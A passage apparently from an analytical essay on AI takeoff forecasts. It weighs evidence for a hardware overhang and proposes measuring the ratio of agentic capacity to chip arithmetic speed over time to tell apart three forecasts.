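
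However, competition already pushes large companies to use their idle arithmetic, and the biggest measured gains come from places where the software was poor. Good evidence for the worry would be a severalfold rise in output per chip at many companies within one quarter, without new hardware, followed by a break in the capability trend. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, roughly half a year ahead of a line that rises 14 points a year from o1-mini, but this is weak evidence at most, and nothing links it to a hardware reserve. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contribution to AI research could speed up progress, but they call the score just one data point.

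Dividing the agentic capacity of the chips in use by their arithmetic speed, for every quarter back to the V100 and on one fixed kind of work, could separate the three forecasts better than more argument. If FLOP/s per dollar is a good enough metric, the ratio should stay within a factor of a few over ten years. If slow memory will hold back takeoff, the ratio should fall steadily. If sudden gains are likely, it should stay flat for long periods and then climb severalfold within a quarter or two. Li has measured only one year, in which the ratio rose about 1.8-fold. That counts against a steady fall, but one year is far too short to choose between the other two forecasts.
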